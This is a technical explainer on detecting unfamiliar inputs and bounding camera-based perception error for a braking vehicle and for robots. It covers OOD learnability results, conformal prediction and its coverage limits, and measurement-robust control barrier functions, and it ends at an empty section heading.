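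The proof by Garov and Chaudhuri shows why detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult. Suppose a single feature describes each image, and its values for familiar images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except possibly for one very narrow gap where the unfamiliar object's value falls. A thousand training images will almost certainly look the same whether or not the gap exists. A learner that accepts values between those of its training images may therefore accept the object, while one that rejects them will reject nearly every familiar image.

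Garov and Chaudhuri prove that when a fraction α of inputs is unfamiliar, no learning method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) on all problems in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. If 10% of images are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%. A detector that accepts every image has an error rate of 10%, so training can guarantee an improvement of at most one percentage point.

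For standard networks, including those that use the softmax or energy score, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap only if the number of possible images is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images technically meet the first condition, but a colour camera with a million pixels and 256 levels per channel can produce more than 10^7,000,000 of them.

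### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable. If only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, some detector is nearly optimal on the familiar images and on every permitted kind of unfamiliar image. With n training images, the error rate can then approach its minimum at a rate close to 1/√n, so halving the excess error takes roughly four times as many images. They prove the same rate when the class of detectors contains a perfect one and has finite complexity, and the images have a density with fixed upper and lower limits. The upper limit prevents unfamiliar images from being concentrated in a vanishingly narrow region.

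Fang and colleagues require a single number of training images to be sufficient for every permitted pair, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri relax this to non-uniform learnability, in which the learner may keep collecting images for as long as the actual distribution requires. Their results all assume that familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
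|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| Unfamiliar images are more than a known distance τ from familiar ones | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The density of familiar or of unfamiliar images changes gradually, within a known limit | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The familiar region is convex (two or more features) | Impossible | Impossible |
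| The familiar region is convex and familiar images have a density (two or more features) | Possible | Impossible |

"Impossible" here means that the assumption alone does not guarantee success. A particular problem may still be easy.

With a known distance τ, the method is simple. The detector accepts a new image if it lies within τ of some training image. It can't accept an unfamiliar image, because the assumption excludes unfamiliar images from that range, so its only errors are familiar images that it rejects. To bound these errors, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the familiar region into M cells, each so small that one training image makes the detector accept the whole cell. For d features and a region of diameter R, M is less than (2√d·R/τ)^d. Their proof shows that

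N = (M/ε)·log(M/δ)

training images are enough to keep the error rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose R is 10 times τ, and ε and δ are both 1%. With two features, M is at most 800 and about 900,000 images are enough. With 10 features, M can reach 10¹⁸ and the formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ images. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the features of real images rarely fill the whole space. But the formula gives no useful guarantee for a network with hundreds of features.

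The nearest-neighbour score works similarly, and Fang and colleagues note that a detector of this kind learns the task when unfamiliar images are far from familiar ones. However, the detector has to measure distance in a space where the two are separated. The dogs that Li and colleagues tested had almost the same features as cats, so τ was practically zero in that feature space. The builder also has to know τ in advance, and it depends partly on objects that nobody has photographed.

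The assumption of gradual change helps with some unfamiliar images that are close to familiar ones. If the density of unfamiliar images is zero wherever familiar images occur and rises only slowly from there, few unfamiliar images lie nearby, and the detector can accept a small region around each training image at little risk. But the builder still needs a limit on how fast the density rises, which is again a claim about unseen objects.

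Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that OOD detection may be less impossible than earlier theory suggested, but part of their paper supports a more pessimistic view. They disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable, using a class of detectors with a VC dimension of only 1. They also concede that their positive results generally fall short of explaining why detectors work on so many benchmarks.

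One possible explanation is that the theorems assume the worst case. A typical unfamiliar object, such as a mattress on the road, wasn't chosen to exploit a gap in the training data, so it may be much easier to detect than the worst case. That is a reasonable hope for most objects, but a classifier trained on cats and trucks can still fail to flag a dog as unfamiliar, even though dogs weren't chosen to fool it.

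### Why a perfect density model is not enough

A generative model learns the distribution of the training images themselves, without needing class labels. Many such models can estimate a density p(x), which is high where training images are common. It seems natural to reject images with a low density, and this avoids the main weakness of a classifier, which learns only what separates its classes. Li and colleagues argue that it is still the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x is unfamiliar is

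p(OOD | x) = α·p(x | OOD) / p(x).

Strictly, p(x) in this formula is the density of all images, but using the density of familiar images alone gives the same ranking. The generative model does not provide the numerator. A truck in unusual colours and an overturned caravan may be equally rare in the training data, so p(x) is the same for both, even if caravans are far more common among the unfamiliar objects on the vehicle's route.

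Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and familiar images have the density 2x. A bright image with x = 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and a dark one with x = 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so the dark image looks less familiar. If the camera stores x³ instead, the new density is the old one divided by the slope 3x², which is 2/(3x). The bright image now has a density of 0.74 and the dark one 6.7, so the ranking is reversed even though the images contain the same information. The ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x) doesn't change, because the slope divides both densities and cancels.

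Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single feature. Familiar images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The true density of familiar images falls with distance from 0, so it ranks images by |x|. Its AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar value u has a larger absolute value than a random familiar value v. This happens when u − v and u + v have the same sign. Both are Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, they are independent, and each is positive with probability Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The AUROC is therefore

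0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855.

The correct ratio of the two densities is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so ranking images by x gives the best possible AUROC, 0.921. A generative model that wrongly places the mean of the familiar images at −10 produces nearly this ranking, because almost every image lies to the right of that mean and the model assigns lower density to larger values of x. This model describes the familiar data very badly, yet it detects the unfamiliar images better than the true density does.

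The wrong model does better only because its error happens to be in the right direction. If the unfamiliar images had a mean of −2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to about 0.079, while the true density's would still be 0.855. If they were equally likely to have a mean of 2 or −2, ranking by |x| would be optimal. So a good density model is a sensible choice for a builder who has no idea where unfamiliar images will lie, but it can't provide a guarantee.

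### When generative models prefer unfamiliar images

With many features, even a perfect density model can assign higher densities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Suppose familiar images have 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and images in thick fog have the same features with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log density falls as the sum of the squared features rises. That sum is about 1,000 for familiar images, give or take 45, and about 250 for foggy ones. Almost every foggy image therefore has a higher density than every familiar image, and the AUROC is close to 0.

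Real generative models make this kind of error too. Li and colleagues cite work by Nalisnick and others showing that such models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. One remedy is to test whether an image is typical, for example by rejecting it if its density is unusually high or low. This would catch the foggy images above. But "typical" has several definitions, and Li and colleagues object that these can give very different results and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

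Researchers also disagree about the cause. Fang and colleagues report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider it implausible that relevant unfamiliar images lie where the true density is high, and argue that tiny errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failures, even without overlap. The fog calculation proves that a perfect model can fail, but it doesn't show which explanation applies to real photographs, and under either explanation the builder can't rely on the density alone.

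A better fit to the familiar data also doesn't reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with an identity matrix. The fit got worse, but OOD detection improved at every step. They also trained normalising flows, a type of generative model that calculates densities exactly, on photographs of faces. Flows that fit the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles.

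### Detecting that the task is going wrong

The vehicle's builder may only need to know whether the vehicle will perform worse, not whether the images are new. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) call a new set of environments OOD only if the robot's expected cost there is higher than in the training distribution. The cost is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot can measure at the end of each run, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle. A change of colour or lighting that leaves the expected cost the same isn't OOD.

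Their method first trains a policy, the rule that turns sensor data into actions, with a guaranteed limit on its expected cost. The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the performance of a learned policy on new examples from the same distribution. For m independent training environments, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected cost ≤ average training cost + √[(D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / (2m)].

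Here D measures how far training moved the distribution of possible policies from one that the engineer fixed before seeing any data.

For the vehicle, one environment could be one approach to an obstacle. The cost is 1 if the vehicle uses more than half of its 4 m reserve, and 0 otherwise. If the cost is 1 in 5% of 10,000 training approaches, D is 50 and δ is 1%, the added term is 6 percentage points and the guaranteed limit is 11%. With 1,000 approaches and the same D, the added term would be about 19 points and the limit 24%.

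Farid and colleagues then test whether the costs in new environments are compatible with the limit. Suppose the vehicle uses more than half its reserve in five of 10 new approaches. If the true rate were 11%, the probability of five or more would be 0.25%, so the test raises an alarm at a significance level of 1%. Four would not raise an alarm, because the probability of four or more is 1.8%. The 11% limit also has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 2%.

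A second test checks for evidence that the new environments are no worse than the training ones. If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown", so the absence of an alarm doesn't count as evidence of safety. The procedure guarantees limits on both kinds of error and, unlike the theorems on individual images, needs no assumption about what unfamiliar images look like.

Farid and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on hardware. A robot arm grasped objects with unfamiliar shapes or in unfamiliar positions, and a drone avoided obstacles as the wind and obstacle density varied. They report that the method detected harmful changes within a few trials and, unlike the methods they compared it with, did not react to irrelevant ones.

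A few trials can reliably detect only a severe change. In the vehicle example, the alarm goes off if five or more approaches in a batch of 10 are bad. If fog triples the rate of bad approaches from 5% to 15%, this happens in only 1% of batches. If the rate rises to 50%, it happens in 62%. The guarantee also assumes that the new environments are independent draws from one distribution, but 10 approaches on the same street may share a bend or a patch of glare. Above all, the test cannot warn of the first caravan because it needs the results of completed approaches, so the builder can use it to withdraw a vehicle from a new city but not to decide when to brake.

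To brake in time, a vehicle must predict a failure while it can still act. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) addresses this problem for robots that rely on cameras. As a simple example of a guarantee, if a predictor gives a timely warning in all of 300 independent failures not used in its training, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a predictor that missed 1% of failures would catch all 300 only 4.9% of the time. The guarantee holds only for failures from the same distribution as the 300, which excludes a caravan that has no counterpart among them. The builder therefore still needs a test like that of Farid and colleagues to detect whether conditions have changed.

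### Ignoring changes that do not matter

A vehicle can also judge single images by their effect on the task. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2019), a generative model replaces an unfamiliar image with familiar ones that it might correspond to, and the prediction network processes these replacements. If the resulting predictions differ, the result is uncertain.

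For an overturned caravan, for example, the replacements might show a truck at 25 m, a van at 31 m and a wall at 40 m. The distance network would give three different answers, and the controller could act on the shortest. For a strange object on a balcony, the replacements might show different balconies but the same clear road, so the predicted distance would stay certain and the vehicle would not brake.

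McAllister and colleagues tested the method on predicting whether a robot's planned actions would lead to a collision, using simulated and real data. They added it to four standard ways of estimating uncertainty, some Bayesian and some not. In each case, it improved the trade-off between how much the robot could drive itself and how many impending crashes it avoided.

These results are experimental and come with no formal guarantee, and the method depends on the generative model preserving whatever matters for the task. If the familiar images closest to a grey mattress on a grey road all show an empty road, the mattress disappears from every replacement. The distance network then outputs the same distance for all of them, and the controller is told with low uncertainty that the road is clear.

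## Turning an uncertainty score into a bound on perception error

At 18 m/s the vehicle has to brake when an obstacle is 40 m away. If the camera-based estimate is 41 m, the controller needs a bound on the error in metres to determine whether the true distance could already be less than 40 m. An uncertainty score is not such a bound, even if it is in metres, like the spread of an ensemble's distance estimates.

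An engineer can relate scores to errors by measuring both on held-out data with known distances. Conformal prediction turns the errors on this data into an error bound. It works with any network and any score, and it guarantees the bound's average coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true value lies within the bound. The guarantee requires new data to be exchangeable with the held-out data, a condition that driving can easily violate.

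### From ratios to metres

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For the vehicle, it has four steps:

1. The engineer sets aside n calibration frames that played no part in training, with true distances from a laser scanner.
2. For each frame, the engineer divides the size of the error by the reported uncertainty u.
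3. The engineer sorts the n ratios and picks the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. Here 1 − α is the desired coverage and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this ratio q.
4. On the road, the error bound for each new frame is q·u.

With 99 calibration frames and 95% coverage, the bound uses the 95th smallest ratio of error to uncertainty, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that ratio is 2.4 and a new frame has an uncertainty of 0.5 m, the bound is 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 m. A reported distance of 41 m then gives a range of 39.8 to 42.2 m, and a controller that acts on the near end of that range will brake.

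The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as is true of independent draws from one distribution. The new frame's ratio is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 calibration ratios. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the error is within the bound. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also gives an upper limit on coverage of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 96% here, if the ratios have a continuous distribution. The procedure is then at most slightly more cautious than requested.

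The proof doesn't require the uncertainty score to be accurate, so a poor score leaves the guarantee intact but makes the bounds less useful. For example, in frames where the vehicle's nose dips, five ensemble members agree to within 0.2 m on a distance that is 15 m too long, so the ratio of error to uncertainty is 75. If four of the 99 calibration frames are like this, they have the four largest ratios, and q is still 2.4. The bound for a dipped frame is then 0.48 m, although the error is 15 m. With a fifth such frame, q rises to 75, and an ordinary frame with an uncertainty of 0.5 m gets a bound of 37.5 m, which would leave the vehicle hardly able to drive.

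When a vehicle brakes for an obstacle, underestimating the distance makes it stop early, while overestimating the distance can cause a crash. The engineer can therefore use the signed ratio (reported distance − true distance)/u as the score, so that the permitted 5% of misses are all overestimates. If the network tends to underestimate, this gives a smaller q for the same coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer a different score, for which the network learns to predict a low and a high quantile of the distance directly. If it predicts 22 m and 27 m, and calibration widens this range by 0.8 m at each end, the reported range is 21.2 to 27.8 m.

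### What 95% coverage leaves open

Exchangeability limits how the engineer may collect the frames. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from one approach show the same obstacle in the same light, so they reveal little about the next obstacle. One random frame from each of 99 approaches would satisfy exchangeability if later approaches come from the same mix of roads, weather and obstacles.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage a builder gets from one set may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this coverage follows a beta distribution. With 99 calibration frames and a target of 95%, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and the true coverage has a 2.5% chance of being below 90%. They recommend about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

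The most important limitation for safety is that coverage is an average over scenes. Suppose 4% of frames come from rainy nights. If the bound fails on every one of them and holds on 99% of the others, the overall coverage is still 95%. So "95% coverage" doesn't mean that the error in the vehicle's current frame has a 95% chance of being within its bound.

No method can give a useful guarantee for each frame without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. When inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 95% coverage for almost every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce ranges with infinite average length. The camera's current image never occurred in the calibration data, so those data cannot rule out a sudden large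 error at that image. The proofs about OOD detection rely on the same difficulty.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of frames. A simple way to meet it is to calibrate for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then make up 0.5% of all frames, so even if they all fall in one group containing 10% of frames, that group still has 95% coverage. But they prove that no method can do essentially better than this, so the vehicle has to use the much wider bounds that 99.5% coverage requires.

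An engineer who names the groups in advance can do better by calibrating separately for each one, for example dry days, rain and night. Each group needs at least 19 frames for 95% coverage, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of frames and the bound is infinite. The vehicle also has to recognise the group while driving. It can detect darkness, but there is no separate calibration for objects the network has never seen.

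### Coverage over a whole drive

At 10 frames a second, a minute of driving contains 600 frames, so 99% coverage per frame gives an expected 600 × 0.01 = 6 misses. If misses were independent, the probability of a minute without any would be only 0.2%. But a smear on the lens or an odd obstacle affects many frames in a row, so misses are more likely to cluster. Clustering makes minutes without a miss more common, but it also produces long runs of misses, which are worse for a controller than isolated ones.

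In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Yang, Pappas and colleagues faced this problem with a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drove along a corridor 1.5 m wide and round a corner while a network estimated its position and heading from 64 laser readings with random noise. They trained the network on 400,000 data points and used another 12,500 for calibration.

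Yang and colleagues lay a grid over the possible positions and headings and calibrate each grid point separately, using repeated noisy readings from that point. They then take the largest of the resulting bounds and add an allowance for states between grid points. Coverage therefore holds at every state in the corridor, not just on average. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because they assume that the sensor readings and the network's output change only at a limited rate from one state to the next. They estimated those limits by sampling, so a faster change somewhere in the corridor could invalidate the bound.

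For 75% coverage, the bound was 0.34, which combines position and heading and so isn't purely in metres. During the runs, 75% of errors were below 0.32, so the bound held. A safety filter that allowed for the bound kept the car safe in 93% of 100 30-second runs, compared with 16% for a filter that treated the estimates as exact.

The formal guarantee for a whole run is far weaker than 93%. If the controller updates m times, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.75^m, which is below 6% after ten updates. With the published settings, the controller has to update at least every 0.007 s, or more than 4,000 times in a run, so the guarantee is practically zero. The car did much better than the guarantee, partly because an error beyond the bound leads to a collision only when the car is close to a wall. Guaranteeing a 99% probability of safety for the whole run this way would require more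 than 400,000 calibration readings at every grid point.

Calibrating whole trajectories avoids multiplying the probabilities. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for predictions of how other road users will move. It gives each recorded trajectory a single score, the largest normalised error at any time and for any road user. For the vehicle, the engineer could record 99 approaches of 60 frames each, keep the largest ratio from each approach, and take the 95th smallest of these maxima. The bound then has a 95% probability of holding in all 60 frames of a new approach. Errors within an approach can be correlated to any degree, because only the approaches have to be exchangeable.

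This method needs more data, because 5,940 labelled frames now provide only 99 scores. To cover 99.9% of approaches, the engineer would have to record at least 999 approaches. The bound can also get wider. It stays the same if the error is constant throughout an approach. But if the errors are Gaussian and independent between frames, a bound that has to hold in all 60 frames is about 1.7 times as wide as one for a single frame, so 1.2 m becomes 2.0 m. Occasional very large errors would make it wider still. If a vehicle makes 100 approaches a day, we should still expect the bound to fail at some point in about five of them.

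### When the bound changes what the camera sees

A bound calibrated on recorded drives can lose its guarantee once the controller starts using it. Suppose the engineer records approaches to obstacles with a controller that brakes at 40 m. With the error bound, the vehicle brakes earlier, approaches more slowly and may pass the obstacles at other angles. The camera then records views that were rare in the calibration data. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls this closed-loop distribution shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for groups of robots, where updating the safety margins may change the distribution of future errors and so invalidate the guarantee.

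Dixit and colleagues solve this problem by making the score independent of how the robot moves. Their robot navigates rooms with chairs, using a pre-trained network that draws a three-dimensional box around each chair. They simulated 400 rooms of 8 × 8 m with one to five chairs and ran the network from 2,000 possible robot positions in each. A room's score is the smallest margin that, when added to each side of every box, makes the boxes fully contain the visible chairs at every position. The score therefore covers the robot's views on any route between those positions.

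They set a limit of 15% on the share of new rooms in which the enlarged boxes fail to contain a chair. They chose the threshold so that this limit holds with 99% confidence for their one calibration set, which accounts for the risk described above of drawing an unrepresentative set. The boxes had to grow by 0.75 m, compared with 0.05 m under ordinary calibration, which averages over rooms and positions. The table shows the results in 100 new simulated rooms when they changed how strongly the route planner favoured getting closer to the goal. A misdetection means that the robot's map showed part of a chair as free space at some point in the run.

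| Calibration | Boxes grow by | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 0.05 m | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 0.05 m | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position in each room | 0.75 m | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position in each room | 0.75 m | 10 | 2% | 0% |

A margin of 0.75 m around every chair would block many routes, but the robot can shrink it as it moves. If every enlarged box contains the chair, so does the overlap of boxes from different positions. The vehicle could overlap its distance ranges in the same way. If one frame gives 24 to 28 m and a later one, converted to the same position, gives 26 to 31 m, the obstacle must be at 26 to 28 m. Unlike averaging, this does not assume that errors are independent, but it does require all the ranges to be right at once. Worst-case calibration provides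 that for most rooms. Per-frame calibration does not, because with 95% coverage per frame, each additional frame is another chance to exclude the true distance.

Better perception also reduces the margin, but retraining the network to improve it leaves less data for calibration. Dixit and colleagues split the 400 rooms between retraining and calibration. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of runs. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76% of runs.

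They then tested a real four-legged robot with 30 arrangements of chairs, using a 0.73 m margin taken from the simulation. The robot was safe in 90% of the trials, above the 85% target. With ordinary calibration, it misjudged free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. However, the real rooms contained four to eight chairs and the calibration rooms one to five, so strictly the guarantee did not apply. The result suggests that the margin tolerates some change in conditions, at least with chairs. The method also assumes that obstacles stand still, and roads have many more kinds of obstacle.

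### Repairing the guarantee after a shift

Worst-case calibration allows for any route through a familiar kind of room, but in a new kind of room the ratios of error to uncertainty may differ from those in the calibration data. Coverage stays the same if a change preserves these ratios, as when fog alters every image but increases errors and uncertainties in proportion. Each method of correcting for harmful changes requires different information.

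Weighting requires the density ratio, which is how much more common each kind of image is on the road than in the calibration data. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration frames were taken at night, but the vehicle drives at night half the time. Each night frame gets a weight of 5, and each day frame a weight of 0.56. The engineer goes up the sorted list until the accumulated weight reaches 95% of the total, which includes the weight of the new frame. For a new night frame, the total is 105, so the accumulated weight has to reach 99.75. This takes all 100 frames, so the bound uses the largest ratio in the sorted list. If night driving rises to 60%, the combined weight of all 100 frames is less than 95% of the total, and the bound for a new night frame is infinite.

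The method assumes that a given kind of image produces the same errors in deployment as in calibration, and that the engineer knows the density ratio between deployment and calibration images. The share of night driving is easy to measure, but for images in general this ratio is as hard to obtain as the one that Li and colleagues found generative models do not provide. For an object that never appeared in calibration, both the ratio and the correct bound are infinite.

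Online adaptation requires true distances instead of a density ratio. After each frame, the system checks whether the bound held. To keep coverage at 95%, it might widen the bound by 0.19 m after a miss and narrow it by 0.01 m after a success, since these changes balance when one frame in 20 is a miss. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies this approach to robots with unknown noise in their motion. A robot can often observe where it ended up soon after moving. Feedback is harder to get for a camera's distance estimates, because a vehicle that could measure the true distance to an obstacle in every frame would not need them.

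Rahaman and colleagues object that adaptive methods guarantee coverage only on average over time, not at each moment. If the bound is 1.2 m when a caravan appears and the error is 15 m, a bound that grows by 0.19 m per frame takes 73 frames to reach 15 m. In those 7.3 s, a vehicle moving at 18 m/s travels 131 m. Adaptation suits slow changes, such as a lens gradually getting dirty, where it is enough to learn the true distances later.

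Robust conformal prediction needs no feedback, but it requires a limit on the size of the shift. A common measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a total variation of at most ρ lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ. If ρ is 3%, a bound calibrated for 95% coverage guarantees 92% coverage, and calibrating for 98% restores the guarantee to 95%. But if 10% of frames show objects that never occurred in calibration, ρ measured on the images is at least 10%, and no choice of α raises this guarantee above 90%.

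*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) takes a similar approach with f-divergences, another family of measures, and enlarges the predicted ranges to match the assumed limit. Rahaman and colleagues use a measure that separates small changes in many scores from large changes in a few. For the vehicle, the engineer might assume that most ratios grow by no more than 0.4 and that at most 3% change arbitrarily, and would then take the 98th smallest of the 99 ratios instead of the 95th and add 0.4. If the 98th is 3.1, an uncertainty of 0.5 m gives a bound of 1.75 m instead of 1.2 m.

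The guarantee holds only if the shift stays within the assumed limit, which the builder has to choose before seeing the new conditions. Rahaman and colleagues reduce the guesswork by measuring part of the shift. Their system observes a quantity such as traffic density or visibility and uses a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for its current value. Robust conformal prediction then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic data and reality. In simulated traffic, their method kept its coverage under several kinds of shift, while a planner calibrated once on fixed data violated safety more often. They found that the robust correction was necessary even when the synthetic data were close to the real data.

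Those tests concerned the movements of other road users, not errors in perception. A similar system for the vehicle could measure visibility and generate foggy images with known distances. This would help with fog, because the vehicle can measure how dense it is, but there is no comparable scale for how an overturned caravan differs from a car.

Yun and Azizan note that existing guarantees for unfamiliar measurements need either new true labels during operation or a known limit on the distribution shift. Their controller has neither, so it multiplies the current uncertainty by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in a filtered calibration set, and they describe the resulting assurance as empirical. The bound's validity then depends on the uncertainty rising when the error does. With a ratio of 2.4, an ensemble spread of 5.8 m for a caravan gives a bound of about 14 m, but the frames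 with a dipped nose still get a bound of only 0.48 m.

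## Making the controller act on the bound

A controller that receives a distance and an error bound can plan for the nearest point in that range. If the reported distance is d and the bound is b, the obstacle may be as close as d − b, so the vehicle must be able to stop within that distance:

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ d − b.

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed, −3 + √(9 + 12(d − b)). The bound takes the place of the fixed 4 m margin. For a reported distance of 40 m, the results are:

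| Error bound | Nearest possible obstacle | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 38 m | 18.6 m/s (67 km/h) |
| 15 m | 25 m | 14.6 m/s (52 km/h) |
| 38 m | 2 m | 2.7 m/s (10 km/h) |

A bound of 38 m is not far-fetched. In the calibration example, five confident mistakes among 99 frames were enough to produce 37.5 m.

A bound that is too small is dangerous. If the bound is 2 m but the obstacle is really at 25 m, the vehicle may be travelling at 18.6 m/s. It covers 9.3 m before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h.

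The controller also needs a correct bound early enough to stop the vehicle. At 18.6 m/s the vehicle needs 38 m to stop. If the bound jumps from 2 m to 15 m when the reported distance is already 40 m, the obstacle may be only 25 m away, and the vehicle can no longer stop before reaching it. With a constant bound of 15 m, the controller has to start braking at a reported distance of 53 m.

This calculation works for a vehicle driving straight at one obstacle. A robot that can also steer needs a rule that covers every combination of position, heading and speed.

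### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) h is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. For the braking vehicle, a suitable choice is the distance left over after a stop:

h = d − 0.5v − v²/12.

At 18 m/s and 40 m, h is 4 m. A safety filter allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In symbols, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

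where the engineer chooses the constant γ. When h reaches zero, the condition forbids any further decrease, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

The condition has to tell the filter which actions it may take. Let x be the state, here distance and speed, and u the control action, here the acceleration. For many machines, the rate of change of h has the form A(x) + B(x)u. A(x) is the rate of change if the controller does nothing, and B(x) is the effect of each unit of control. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

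minimise ½‖u − u_plan‖² subject to A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −γh(x).

It therefore leaves the planned action u_plan alone if that action meets the condition, and otherwise picks the nearest action that does.

For the vehicle, A is −v and B is −(0.5 + v/6). Suppose γ is 1 per second and the plan is to continue at 18 m/s, where B is −3.5. At 54 m, h is 18 m and the filter doesn't intervene. At 47 m it requires braking at 2 m/s², and at 40 m it requires 4 m/s². On the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the required braking is 6v/(v + 3), which is always less than the 6 m/s² the brakes can deliver. This example assumes the brakes act instantly and keeps the 0.5v term in h as a reserve for their actual delay.

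### Adding the error bound to the condition

The filter has only the estimate x̂, and an action that meets the condition at x̂ may violate it at the true state x. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor et al., 2020) derives a stricter condition that ensures the action meets the original one at both x̂ and x.

Write the condition as C(x, u) ≥ 0, where C(x, u) = A(x) + B(x)u + γh(x). The derivation asks how much C can change when x̂ replaces x. Lipschitz constants answer this. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its value can change per unit change in its input. Let L_A, L_B and L_h be the constants of A, B and γh. If x̂ is within ε of x, then for the same action u,

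|C(x, u) − C(x̂, u)| ≤ ε(L_A + L_h + L_B‖u‖).

If C(x̂, u) is at least as large as the right-hand side, C(x, u) can't be negative. The measurement-robust condition is therefore

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(L_A + L_h + L_B‖u‖) ≥ −γh(x̂).

The error bound has become a safety margin. When ε is zero, the ordinary condition returns.

Suppose the vehicle knows its own speed exactly and only the distance is uncertain. A and B don't depend on distance, so L_A and L_B are zero, and L_h equals γ. At 18 m/s and a reported 40 m, a bound of 2 m raises the required braking from 4 to 4.6 m/s². The ordinary condition would require the same braking at 38 m, so here the method is equivalent to using the shortest distance within the bound.

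The term L_B‖u‖ matters when the effect of an action depends on the uncertain state. If a robot may be wrong about whether an obstacle is to its left or right, a sharp turn could take it towards the obstacle, so the condition penalises large actions. The term also makes the optimisation harder, because the constraint now contains the norm of u. The problem is still convex, though, and standard second-order cone solvers can solve it during operation.

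Dean and colleagues also calculate how large an error the method can tolerate. Some action meets the condition if ε is smaller than at least one of the two ratios

‖B(x̂)‖ / L_B and (A(x̂) + γh(x̂)) / (L_A + L_h).

If ε is below the left-hand ratio, the controller can predict the effect of its actions accurately enough to push the system towards safety. If ε is below the right-hand ratio, the system is safe even if the controller does nothing.

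This result assumes that actions can be arbitrarily strong. For the vehicle, L_B is zero, so in theory any distance error is tolerable. But with a bound of 15 m at 18 m/s, the condition requires braking at 8.3 m/s², and the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s². For such cases, engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition for a large penalty in the optimisation. The filter then always returns an action, but as Dean and colleagues acknowledge, it may no longer enforce safety.

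They tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When they shifted the measured pitch by a constant 0.2, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but not under the robust one. They then estimated position and pitch from the images of a fixed virtual camera, using a model trained on 800 labelled images. Again, only the robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set. These results illustrate the method but don't confirm the guarantee, because the largest estimation error in the robust camera run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, and they estimated the Lipschitz constants by sampling points on a grid.

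### Why the bound fails on unfamiliar inputs

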